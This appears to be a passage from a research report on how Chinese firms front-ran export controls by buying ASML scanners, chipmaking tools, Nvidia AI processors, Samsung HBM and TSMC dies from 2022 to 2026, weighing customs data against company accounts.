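The bureau would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned fabs above these limits and would consider foreign-owned fabs in China case by case. The licence requirement applied to any item under US export rules, even ordinary goods that the rules did not list by name, as JD Supra explained. A fab making advanced chips could no longer freely buy even a simple American replacement part. From 12 October, Americans also needed a licence to support development or production at these fabs, which cut off much of the help that came with the machines.

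The restrictions on machines took effect on the day the bureau announced them, whereas the rule on Huawei's chips had given TSMC 120 days to finish them. Advanced fabs could still use what they had already received, but they had no grace period in which to buy more. Fabs making older chips could still buy American machines and parts and get help with them. ASML said it could continue to ship everything except EUV machines from the Netherlands to China. Chinese firms could therefore still buy a great deal before the next round of controls.

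### SMIC buys through a slump

By late 2022 the chip shortage had turned into a glut, so SMIC's purchases then are better evidence of early buying than its purchases in 2021. A company that buys only to meet current demand should buy less when its customers do, but SMIC's spending rose, according to its third- and fourth-quarter results.

| SMIC in 2022 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $1.67 billion | $1.82 billion | $1.99 billion |
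| Inventories at the end of the quarter | $1.45 billion | $1.70 billion | $1.91 billion |
| Share of capacity in use | 97.1% | 92.1% | 79.5% |
| Wafers shipped (millions, counted as 200mm wafers) | 1.89 | 1.80 | 1.57 |

In November 2022, five weeks after the new rules, SMIC raised its planned capital spending for the year from $5.0 billion to $6.6 billion. It had made a bigger increase in 2020, from $3.1 billion to $6.7 billion, which was more than twice its 2019 revenue. SMIC said it raised the 2022 plan because it had to pay in advance for equipment with long delivery times. It also wanted to keep its expansion on track, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Top China chipmaker SMIC sees ‘no end’ to market downturn* (2022). According to TelecomLead's *SMIC raises capital expenditure to $6.6 billion*, TrendForce thought SMIC was trying to reduce the risk from export controls, and said the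 money was for machines that SMIC would install in three new fabs in 2023.

If TrendForce was right, this was front-running rather than stockpiling, since SMIC knew where and when it would install the machines. SMIC eventually spent $6.35 billion and planned to spend about the same in 2023, although it expected revenue to fall by more than 10%.

SMIC was also still short of at least one important kind of machine, which spare machines for other steps could not replace. In February 2023 it said that mass production at SMIC Jingcheng, its new Beijing fab, would start one or two quarters late because "bottleneck equipment" had not arrived.

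The rise in inventories is harder to interpret. They grew by 32 percent in six months while wafer shipments fell by 17 percent, which fits a company storing parts and materials. But a foundry's inventories also include chips in production and chips that customers have not yet collected, and these tend to pile up in a slump. The quarterly accounts do not separate these chips from parts and materials. SMIC did warn in its *Annual Report 2022* that the world had few qualified suppliers of certain important parts, materials and machines, and that most were outside China.

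### The scramble of early 2023

China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell sharply in November and December 2022. In December the country imported 4,789 machines, 35.3 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to Pan in *Tech war*. This figure counts a small cleaning tool the same as a scanner, so the fall in value may have been quite different. The American rules must have caused some of the decline, but chip sales had also begun to slump.

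Chinese firms began rushing to buy again in January 2023, after news that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to restrict exports of some machines too. Neither government had yet published its terms, so buyers did not know which machines would be restricted or when. Two people in the supply chain told Pan that some of China's largest chip firms had stepped up their stockpiling. One of them, a Tokyo-based buyer of Japanese products for Chinese customers, said that some firms were "overbuying" parts and machines beyond their current production plans. Traders in second-hand machines also reported many more enquiries.

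Chinese toolmakers were also stockpiling, because their machines used foreign parts and the October rules had restricted their supplies. One large Beijing equipment firm had filled several warehouses with materials and components, including some not under US export controls, apparently because it expected the restrictions to spread.

Pan noted that little hard data yet supported these accounts, and customs figures for the following months did not support them either. According to David and Stewart, China imported less chipmaking equipment in the first half of 2023 than in the first half of 2022. The accounts could still be accurate. Parts cost much less than machines, so even large stockpiles of them might hardly change the import total, and American sales to advanced fabs had largely stopped, which would have lowered it. New machines also took many months to deliver, so most of the machines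 Chinese firms ordered in the scramble could not have reached China before the second half of the year.

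## The surge in lithography imports, mid-2023 to 2024

China's imports of chipmaking machines began to climb in June 2023, and by the autumn Dutch lithography scanners were arriving at several times the previous year's rate. Japan and the Netherlands had just restricted exports of such machines, but they had given buyers months of notice. ASML also held Dutch licences to ship its best immersion scanners to China until the end of 2023. Many news reports described the surge as stockpiling, while ASML said it was filling orders that its Chinese customers had placed long before.

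### The Japanese and Dutch rules of 2023

Japan's trade ministry released a first version of its export rule on 31 March 2023 (Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang's *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023)). It issued the final texts on 23 May and began enforcing them on 23 July (CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023)). Buyers therefore had almost four months' notice of the licence requirement. Of the 23 types of machine on the list, eleven deposit thin films on wafers and only four are for lithography (IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*). The rule applies to every destination, but 42 countries and territories, not including China, get a simpler procedure (Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* (2023)).

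The Dutch government gave even longer notice, nearly six months. It announced in March 2023 that controls were coming, and ASML replied that turning them into law would take time (Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch government updates export controls*). The government published the rule on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September.

The Dutch rule doesn't name China or any ASML model. The official text, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), sets two technical limits for DUV scanners. The first is the smallest feature a machine can print:

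smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and the water in an immersion scanner increases it. ASML's immersion machines use 193nm light and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a resolution of 36nm. Its best dry machines use the same light with an aperture of 0.93, which gives 52nm. The rule's limit is 45nm, so it covers immersion scanners but not dry ones.

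The second limit concerns overlay, which is how accurately a scanner lines up a new pattern with one already printed on the wafer. Overlay matters most when a fab prints a single layer in several exposures to get finer features than one exposure allows. The 2023 Dutch rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.50nm or better. That meant the NXT:2000i and later models, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). The slightly older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i remained outside the rule.

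### Which scanners could still ship

ASML applied for licences before the rule took effect. On 31 August, it announced that it had licences to keep shipping restricted machines to China until the end of the year (TechNode's *ASML's export of chip-making machines to China valid until year end* (2023)). The licences covered the NXT:2000i and later models from 1 September, and ASML said its customers knew that these shipments would probably end on 1 January 2024 (China Services Info's *ASML to ship advanced chip tools to China till year end* (2023)). The effective deadline for Chinese buyers of these machines was therefore 31 December.

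The Dutch government cut that period short for a few customers in China. ASML disclosed in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the government had partly revoked a licence for the company's two newest immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. Chinese fabs were therefore still expecting ASML's best immersion scanners in the last weeks of 2023.

By then, exports of the older immersion models were also partly restricted. The US government published new rules on 17 October 2023, which took effect 30 days later. For certain scanners, the rules removed the minimum share of American content needed to trigger US controls, which brought Dutch-made machines under American rules. ASML then needed US licences to ship the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to a limited number of advanced Chinese fabs. In January 2024 its finance chief, Roger Dassen, expected refusals for "a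 handful of fabs" and no licences for the NXT:2000i and later models (Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024)).

In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of these older models by extending its rule to scanners with an overlay of up to 2.40nm. It published the change on 6 September and applied it the next day, which left buyers no time to stockpile first. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) said that officials would judge each application separately and that the measure was "not an export ban". ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called it a technical change with no effect on the company's financial outlook.

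| ASML scanner | September to December 2023 | January to 6 September 2024 | From 7 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i and later | Ships under Dutch licences, partly revoked in December | Needs a Dutch licence; ASML expects none for China | Needs a Dutch licence |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Ships freely until mid-November, then needs a US licence for a few advanced fabs | Needs a US licence for a few advanced fabs | Needs a Dutch licence for any fab in China |
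| Dry DUV models | Outside the Dutch rule | Outside the Dutch rule | Outside the Dutch rule |

### Monthly imports

No single published series covers the whole surge, so the figures come from several counts of Chinese customs data. The Financial Times counted imports for June and July 2023 (Tom's Hardware, *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools*, 2023), and Nikkei counted them for the third quarter (TechNode, 2023). The October total comes from Cao's *China sees surge in value of semiconductor-manufacturing equipment orders* (2023). The Dutch lithography figures come from two South China Morning Post articles, *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* and *China's imports of Dutch chip-making equipment surged tenfold in November*. The 2024 count is Bloomberg's, as reported by Mobile World Live (2024). The approximate figures below are calculated from growth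 rates.

| Period | Goods counted | Imports | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| June and July 2023 | Chipmaking machines | nearly $5 billion | $2.9 billion |
| July to September 2023 | Chipmaking machines | $8.75 billion | about $4.5 billion |
| September 2023 | Dutch lithography machines | $1.3 billion | about $67 million |
| October 2023 | Machines for chips, blank wafers and flat panels | $4.3 billion | $2.4 billion |
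| October 2023 | Dutch lithography machines | $673 million | n/a |
| November 2023 | Dutch lithography machines | $763 million | about $66 million |
| January to July 2024 | Chipmaking machines | $25.9 billion | $18.0 billion |

China's imports of Dutch lithography equipment grew 1,850 percent in September 2023 and 1,050 percent in November, mostly because it had imported so little in the same months of 2022. Imports in each of those months were about $66 million, enough to buy one or two advanced scanners. Over the whole of 2022, China's imports of Dutch chipmaking equipment averaged $214 million a month. Imports in September 2023 were about six times that average, and those in November were between three and four times.

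Imports in the first seven months of 2024 were 44 percent higher than a year earlier, but this also overstates the growth, though to a lesser degree, because early 2023 was a weak period. Compared with the same months of 2022, when China imported $21.6 billion, the increase was 20 percent.

Bloomberg also counted almost $40 billion of imports for all of 2023 (Business Post's *China imports of semiconductor chips soar in bid to beat US curbs* (2024)). Subtracting the $18.0 billion for January to July leaves about $22 billion for the last five months. If Bloomberg counted the same goods each time, China's monthly imports averaged about $2.6 billion in the first seven months of 2023, $4.4 billion from August to December and $3.7 billion in the first seven months of 2024.

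Estimates of China's chipmaking equipment imports in 2023 differ considerably. Hsiao (2024), in *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*, gave a total of $27.4 billion, up 46 percent. David and Stewart's total of $42.5 billion was up 21 percent, and Bloomberg's was up 14 percent. Hsiao added up ten tariff lines for machines that make chips, excluding parts and testing equipment. This narrower total grew faster because surging lithography imports made up a larger share of it.

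### Checking a figure by its unit value

TechNode reported that China imported 42 lithography systems in November 2023 for $8.168 billion, including 16 Dutch machines for $7.627 billion. These values appear to be mistaken, because they imply an average price of $194 million per machine and $477 million per Dutch machine. An ordinary EUV scanner costs €160 million to €180 million and the newest kind almost €500 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. ASML has never delivered either kind to China.

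The total is also too high, since a single month could hardly have accounted for nearly all of the year's spending. By Hsiao's figures, China spent $7.1 billion in 2023 on the tariff line that covers most scanners, or $8.8 billion with the line for "step and repeat aligners". TechNode's article also put the average price of the Dutch machines only 46 percent above October's, but at $477 million each they would have cost about fifteen times October's average.

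TechNode took its figures from a South China Morning Post article but misplaced the decimal point by one place. The article gives $816.8 million for all 42 machines and $762.7 million for the 16 Dutch ones. TrendForce's *Surge in Chip Manufacturing Equipment Imports from the Netherlands to China* (2023) quotes the same article with the correct figures.

With the error removed, the Dutch machines cost $48 million each in November, up from $32 million in October. Chinese fabs were probably receiving a larger share of advanced models. The other 26 machines in November cost about $2 million each, so the average for all 42, $19 million, is not a typical price.

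Unit values can also show when machine counts are misleading. Hsiao's table lists Chinese imports of 2,425 ion implanters (machines that add impurities to silicon) in 2022 and 425 in 2023, yet their total value rose by a quarter. The average price rose from $0.44 million to $3.13 million, so the 2022 count must have included many small or cheap items. The widely quoted rise in the average price of Dutch equipment, from $14 million to almost $30 million, also includes other kinds of items. Only 176 of the 244 items counted in 2023 were lithography machines.

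### ASML's sales to China

The customs data can be checked against ASML's accounts, but China's share of the company's system sales is often confused in reports with its share of total revenue. System sales cover new and refurbished machines, while total revenue also includes servicing and upgrades for machines already in place.

| ASML | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of system sales | 29% | 41% |
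| System sales to China | about €6.4 billion | about €8.9 billion |
| China's share of total revenue | 26.3% | 36.1% |
| Total revenue from China | about €7.2 billion | €10.2 billion |

The 2023 shares come from Counterpoint Research and from T0@st, a TechPowerUp editor who quoted ASML's annual report. The 2024 shares come from heise online and DiskMFR's *ASML Announces Beijing Repair Center After 2025*. *Financial performance*, a chapter of ASML's 2024 annual report, gives the worldwide totals to which the shares apply.

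ASML's total sales to China include servicing and upgrades, worth about €0.9 billion in 2023 and €1.3 billion in 2024, while its system sales do not. Comparing China's 29 percent share of system sales in 2023 with its 36 percent share of total sales in 2024 therefore understates the increase. System sales to China rose by about 40 percent in 2024, while ASML's worldwide system sales fell slightly.

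China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 24 percent in the second and 46 percent in the third, according to TrendForce. It fell to 39 percent in the fourth quarter and was 49 percent in the second quarter of 2024. The 49 percent is a share of system sales, although AJOT's *Chinese imports of chip gear hit record $26 billion this year* described it as nearly half of ASML's total revenue.

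ASML's figures agree well with customs data. Its system sales to China in 2023 were about $6.9 billion at that year's exchange rate, and Hsiao counted $7.2 billion of Dutch equipment. Machines from ASM and other Dutch firms could easily make up the difference. This agreement is good evidence that the surge in Dutch imports was real and that few of ASML's machines reached China through third countries.

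### Five toolmakers' sales

In October 2025 the US House Select Committee on the CCP published revenue figures for ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. The five companies received $38 billion from China in their 2024 financial years, 66 percent more than in 2022 and 39 percent of their worldwide revenue. The committee wants much stricter controls and stressed the numbers that support its case, but the companies supplied the data and saw summaries of the findings before publication.

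At the pace of the first seven months, imports for 2024 would reach about $44 billion. This total shouldn't match the toolmakers' figure, because theirs includes servicing, which customs officers don't record as imported machines, and leaves out all other suppliers, such as Canon, Nikon and ASM. The committee put the five companies' share of the world market at 80 to 85 percent.

The periods also differ, because Tokyo Electron's financial year begins in April and its "2024" is not the calendar year. A toolmaker may also record a sale only when the customer accepts the machine, which can be months after it clears customs. The $38 billion total covers sales to chip plants in China, which may include foreign-owned ones. It also includes machines that American companies sold to China through third countries, which US export figures omit.

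### Three explanations and what they predict

Chinese firms may have bought scanners early to get them before export controls took effect. They may also have been receiving machines from old orders, after customers elsewhere postponed theirs, or have needed equipment for new fabs making older types of chips.

| Explanation | Timing | Models | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-running | Deliveries peak before each deadline and then fall | Mostly models about to be restricted | Mostly advanced fabs about to lose access |
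| Backlog | Orders date from before the rules; the surge ends once ASML has filled them | Lithography above all, because scanners had been scarce | Earlier customers, while buyers elsewhere take fewer machines |
| Expansion at mature nodes | Purchases stay high after the deadlines | All kinds of machine, including unrestricted ones | Mostly fabs making older chips |

#### Old orders

ASML attributed the surge to its order backlog. In October 2023 it told investors that most of the machines it shipped to China that year had been ordered in 2022 (Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*). In the previous two years it had delivered well under half of what Chinese customers ordered, because demand exceeded supply everywhere. Customers in other countries then postponed their purchases, which freed machines for China. ASML's *Annual Report 2023* adds that some of these customers' fabs were not ready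 and that demand for their chips was weak.

ASML's backlog of Chinese orders could account for the whole increase in China's imports of Dutch lithography machines in 2023. By Hsiao's count, China imported 93 machines in 2021, 78 in 2022 and 176 in 2023. If the 171 machines imported in 2021 and 2022 were less than half of what customers had ordered, ASML had yet to deliver more than 171 at the end of 2022, which exceeds the 2023 increase of 98. The customs count may, however, include used machines that ASML did not sell.

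The order dates also suggest that the surge was not a sudden reaction to the Dutch rule. Jan-Peter Kleinhans of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, put ASML's delivery time at about 18 months, so machines shipped in late 2023 would have been ordered in mid-2022, before the US rules of October 2022 and well before the scramble of early 2023. Nikkei's figures came with a shorter estimate of six months to a year for chipmaking equipment in general, and TechNode inferred that Chinese firms had probably ordered in anticipation of a ban. For ASML's scanners, Kleinhans's estimate fits the company's own account better.

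But old orders can be precautionary too. Chinese chipmakers had feared losing their suppliers since 2020, and some may have ordered more scanners than they needed. A customer that expects to receive less than half its order also has a reason to inflate it.

ASML's account also does not explain why Chinese customers still wanted the machines when chip demand was weak in China too. SMIC was using less than 80 percent of its capacity at the end of 2022. Foreign chipmakers in that position postponed deliveries, while Chinese ones accepted as many machines as they could get. The backlog explains how ASML could supply so many scanners in 2023, but Chinese firms must have taken them because of expansion plans, fear of the controls or both.

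#### Deadlines

Some of the buying coincided closely with the deadlines. According to Hsiao, imports of Japanese equipment grew fastest in July, when Japan's rule took effect, and in December. The July peak is consistent with firms buying ahead of the rule, but the December peak came five months too late for that, and at least part of it reflects the comparison with a year earlier, when imports had collapsed.

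Deliveries of Dutch scanners are less consistent with a rush to use the licences before they ended. Such a rush should have produced the highest deliveries in the last quarter of 2023, but China's share of ASML's sales peaked in the third. Dutch lithography imports in October and November were each little more than half of September's. ASML's limited production capacity might have spread out a rush, but it doesn't explain why deliveries fell.

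Sander Tordoir of the Centre for European Reform called the surge a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up" in the South China Morning Post. If buying ahead of restrictions was the main cause, imports should have dropped sharply in January 2024. Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket* (2024) reports that China imported 32 lithography systems in January and February, and that imports were 45 percent lower than in the previous quarter. If this compares two months with three, however, the monthly rate fell by only about 17 percent. *China's semiconductor equipment imports hit a record high* (2024), published by the parts distributor IBS Electronics, puts purchases from ASML in the first quarter at $2.17 billion, or $722 million a month, almost exactly the average for October and November 2023.

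Imports of all chipmaking machines fell by about 16 percent, from $4.4 billion a month in late 2023 to $3.7 billion a month in 2024. If the 2024 pace was normal, Chinese firms bought about $3.5 billion more than usual in the last five months of 2023, which is a rough measure of how much they brought forward to beat the deadlines. This estimate would be too low if they were still stockpiling in 2024, and too high if some of the extra machines were late deliveries.

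#### Models

Chinese fabs bought restricted scanners while they could. ASML obtained licences to sell them, and the rise in unit value in November suggests that advanced machines made up a growing share of imports. Dassen said the third-quarter sales were for "mid-critical and mature nodes", according to TrendForce. That describes the chips customers said they would make, so the sales could still have included NXT:2000i machines. Customs data don't distinguish between immersion models.

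Sales to China rose after ASML could no longer ship these models, which suggests that fear of losing them did not drive most of the buying. According to the Select Committee, China bought most of ASML's dry scanners in both 2023 and 2024, but most of its immersion scanners only in 2024, when the best models were no longer available. AJOT described the systems sold to China in spring 2024 as older and unrestricted.

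Weak demand elsewhere again let ASML sell more to China. ASML's worldwide sales of non-EUV machines grew by about €0.6 billion in 2024, while its system sales to China, none of which were EUV, grew by about €2.6 billion. Other countries' purchases of non-EUV machines must therefore have fallen by about €2 billion. Weak demand elsewhere, one part of ASML's backlog explanation, thus held for a second year, but the backlog is a weaker explanation for the 2024 sales. Deliveries in 2023 roughly equalled the minimum backlog at the end of 2022, so for sales to grow again in 2024, Chinese customers must have had a much larger backlog than that minimum or placed many new orders.

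If Chinese firms were expanding at mature nodes, they would buy more of every kind of machine, because a new fab needs equipment for each step. By Hsiao's figures, China's imports of chipmaking equipment other than lithography rose by 26 percent in 2023, led by machines that deposit films from gases. This supports expansion as an explanation, especially as the world market was weak. But lithography imports rose by 121 percent, more than four times as fast. New fabs alone would not explain that difference, so most of the lithography increase in 2023 must have another cause. The backlog is the most likely one, since it consisted of scanners that Chinese fabs had been waiting for.

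#### Buyers

The chipmakers SMIC, YMTC, SwaySure, SiEn and Pengxinxu, all of which the US had restricted by October 2025, were each among the 30 largest Chinese customers of all five toolmakers. For four of the toolmakers, companies that are now restricted provided 45 percent of Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024. These figures support the front-running explanation more than ASML's emphasis on mature chips would suggest.

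The 45 percent figure, however, includes sales from before the restrictions. The US did not list SwaySure, SiEn and Pengxinxu until December 2024. The committee links all three to Huawei and argues that firms like them bought machines that restricted companies could not get. But they were also equipping new fabs, so they would have bought many machines anyway. SMIC made both older and advanced chips, and a sale to SMIC doesn't show which production line received the machine.

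State-owned companies supplied 69 percent of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, which helps explain why Chinese fabs kept buying through a slump. A state-owned company can build capacity for political reasons when a private competitor would wait. More than half of the revenue came from companies the US had still not restricted in 2025, which is consistent with expansion at mature nodes.

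#### The purchases of 2024

Expansion continued well into 2024. SMIC's capital spending was $2.3 billion in the second quarter, and Tokyo Electron's sales to China rose by 80 percent from a year earlier, according to Mobile World Live. SEMI expected Chinese chipmakers' capacity to grow by 14 percent in 2025, to 10.1 million wafers a month, which would require much new equipment. But ASML and ASM reported in July 2024 that Chinese fabs were having trouble absorbing machines, which suggests that some had arrived before the fabs could use them.

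Bloomberg attributed that year's record imports to fear of further controls. The fear was reasonable, because American officials had been pressing their allies to tighten the rules since March. But stockpiling is hard to distinguish from expansion. A company equipping a mature-node fab and a company storing scanners in case of another ban would both have bought the NXT:1980i, and customs data and ASML's accounts record both purchases the same way.

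## AI processors and memory bought ahead of controls, 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rules on chipmaking machines also stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI processors, the A100 and H100, to China without a licence. Nvidia designed weaker models for Chinese customers, and the US government later restricted those too. Chinese internet companies placed huge orders for these models but often received only a fraction of what they ordered. Huawei stockpiled processor dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea for Ascend, the AI processors it designs. Those parts went into most of the Ascend processors it made in 2024 and 2025.

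### Nvidia's first China models

The A800 and H800 exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the originals. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia's processors, partly because they feared new controls. About $1 billion was for 100,000 A800s due in 2023, and the other $4 billion was for processors due in 2024.

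The US rules of October 2023 covered both models. They gave 30 days' notice, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement for its chips applied at once. The companies had ordered early to get ahead of the rules, but up to four fifths of the order, by value, could not be delivered until the following year, which was too late. They wanted the chips for new AI services, so they would probably have installed most of them straight away.

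### The H20 orders of early 2025

Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, was weak enough that it initially needed no export licence. The Information, a technology publication, reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export them. Nvidia's management said on the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* that the rule gave the company no grace period to sell its inventory.

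Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion between 27 January, when its quarter began, and the rule. It had expected to ship another $2.5 billion by 27 April. Sales averaged about $63 million a day before the rule, and Nvidia had planned for $140 million a day after it, so deliveries were speeding up when the rule arrived. Either fear of a ban or the boom in Chinese AI services that followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January would explain this. Actual and expected sales totalled $7.1 billion, less than half of the reported orders. The remaining orders must have been for later delivery, or buyers had asked for more than they expected to get.

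Nvidia also bore part of the cost of the rush, taking a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments because it had no market for the chip outside China.

| Nvidia's quarter ending | Sales of China models or licensed chips | H20 write-down |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s | $4.5 billion |
| July 2025 | n/a | $180 million reversed |
| October 2025 | about $50 million of H20s | n/a |
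| October 2026 | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips | n/a |

The accounts of Nvidia (2026) show the reversal. The H20 sales figure for October 2025 comes from VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Total revenue was $57 billion. The US government had approved H20 sales again by August 2025, but the large orders Nvidia hoped for never came, which Nvidia blamed on geopolitics and Chinese competitors. The drop is weak evidence of earlier stockpiling because Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chip.

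### The H200 and Beijing's limits

The H200 is from the same Hopper generation as the H20 but is much more powerful. In January 2026 the US government began considering licences for it case by case. The chips travel through the United States so that the government can collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Since then Beijing has been the main obstacle to sales.

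| 2026 | Number of H200s | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|
| January | more than 400,000 | Purchases Beijing approved for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent |
| May | up to 75,000 each | US licences for about ten Chinese firms |
| July | fewer than 200,000 in all | Purchases Beijing was reportedly prepared to allow |
| August | about 10,000 each | Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent |
| November | about 600,000 | Chips waiting in Hong Kong |

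The January figure comes from a Reuters story reposted by LexisNexis. By May, Beijing had told companies to pause their orders and nobody had received a chip, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reports the first deliveries of any size. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the US limit at 100,000 chips per firm and reports that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

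The July and November figures come from *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (2026). Chinese officials were willing to let companies use some H200s to train AI models, but wanted them to run finished models on Chinese processors where possible.

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to ship more, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). The H20 is also a Hopper chip, so sales of both models have stopped for now.

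The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, enough for about 96,000 chips. Almost none of the 600,000 had arrived before July. Many may still belong to Nvidia or may have arrived after the quarter ended, or Reuters' two sources may have overestimated the number. The buyers are waiting for permission to use the chips, not saving them for a future cutoff, although Reuters calls them a stockpile.

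Prices suggest that Chinese companies have few spare Nvidia processors. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier.

Companies have also ordered weaker products that need no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards for over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, put total Chinese orders above 6 million cards, twice what Nvidia could supply worldwide in 2027. Nvidia told some customers to expect 5 to 10 percent of what they had asked for. As with ASML's scanners, customers may have inflated their orders because of the shortage, so the orders are a poor measure of how many cards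 Chinese firms need. Nvidia won't begin commercial shipments until early 2027.

### Why an AI processor needs HBM

The two main parts of an AI processor are the logic die, which does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the AI model and feeds it to the die. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies. They place the stacks right beside the logic die and connect them to it with thousands of tiny wires, which carry far more data than the connections to ordinary memory on a circuit board.

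The speed of this connection matters because a chatbot has to read its model from memory repeatedly as it writes. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI processor in 2025, can read about 3,200 gigabytes a second, so it can go through a 100-gigabyte model at most 32 times a second. With memory that delivered 100 gigabytes a second, it could do so only once a second, and its calculating circuits would be idle nearly all the time. Processing many users' requests together lets each reading serve all of them, but fast memory is still essential.

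A 910C is therefore unfinished without HBM. Huawei can't substitute cheaper memory, because the package is built around HBM stacks. It can design a different processor for slower memory, as it did in 2026, but that processor suits fewer kinds of work.

### The rush for Samsung's memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In August 2024 Reuters reported, in an article carried by Qatar Tribune, that Huawei, Baidu, Tencent and several start-ups were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected US restrictions. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the companies had been buying more since early that year. One of them said China had provided about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

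Most of the demand was for HBM2E, a version two generations behind the most advanced, which Huawei was already using in its Ascend processors. Samsung was the natural supplier because SK Hynix had sold out for the year and Micron had not sold HBM to China since 2023.

The 30 percent share doesn't show how much of this memory Chinese companies stored. They were also making more AI processors, and Samsung sold less HBM to American customers than SK Hynix did, which would make China's share look large.

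The US government announced its HBM rule on 2 December 2024. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the rule uses a measure called memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area of the package or stack in square millimetres

A supplier needs a US licence to sell any customer in China high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth density above 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, and the US government will normally refuse it. This covers HBM2E and everything newer. Suppliers can still sell the older HBM2, but only directly to the final user, who may not put it into AI processors. The foreign direct product rule extends the restriction to Samsung and SK Hynix.

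Suppliers had until 31 December to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It puts Samsung's direct sales at 11.4 million stacks and China's total from all suppliers and routes at 13 million.

If the December figure is right, that month's purchases are among the clearest cases of front-running since 2018. Seven million stacks are enough for 875,000 910Cs, more than all the Ascend processors that Huawei is thought to have made in 2025. No Chinese company could have used that much memory in a month. Samsung must have had many of the stacks ready, which is plausible because the press had been reporting the coming restrictions for months.

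The research institute Epoch AI also starts from 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Even at $15 a gigabyte, the price Epoch assumes for smuggled HBM, the stacks would have cost about $3.1 billion.

### Processor dies from TSMC

Huawei also had a large stock of logic dies. It obtained more than 2.9 million of them from TSMC through an intermediary, in violation of US export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI puts the cost of the wafers at about $500 million, or roughly $170 per die.

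The TSMC dies that TechInsights found in Huawei's AI processors came with HBM2E memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*. Both Korean companies said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls.

SMIC could also make Ascend dies, but it was slow to increase production and had to discard many as faulty. TSMC's dies gave SMIC time to improve. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, and thought SMIC could easily make enough by then.

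### From parts to finished processors

The older Ascend 910B needs one logic die and four HBM stacks. The 910C needs two dies and eight stacks. Some packages fail during assembly, so the number of finished 910Cs is:

910Cs = the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (stacks ÷ 8) × share of packages that work

Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of packages work and that Huawei received 80 percent of China's HBM.

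| Stock | Quantity | Enough for this many 910Cs | After packaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|
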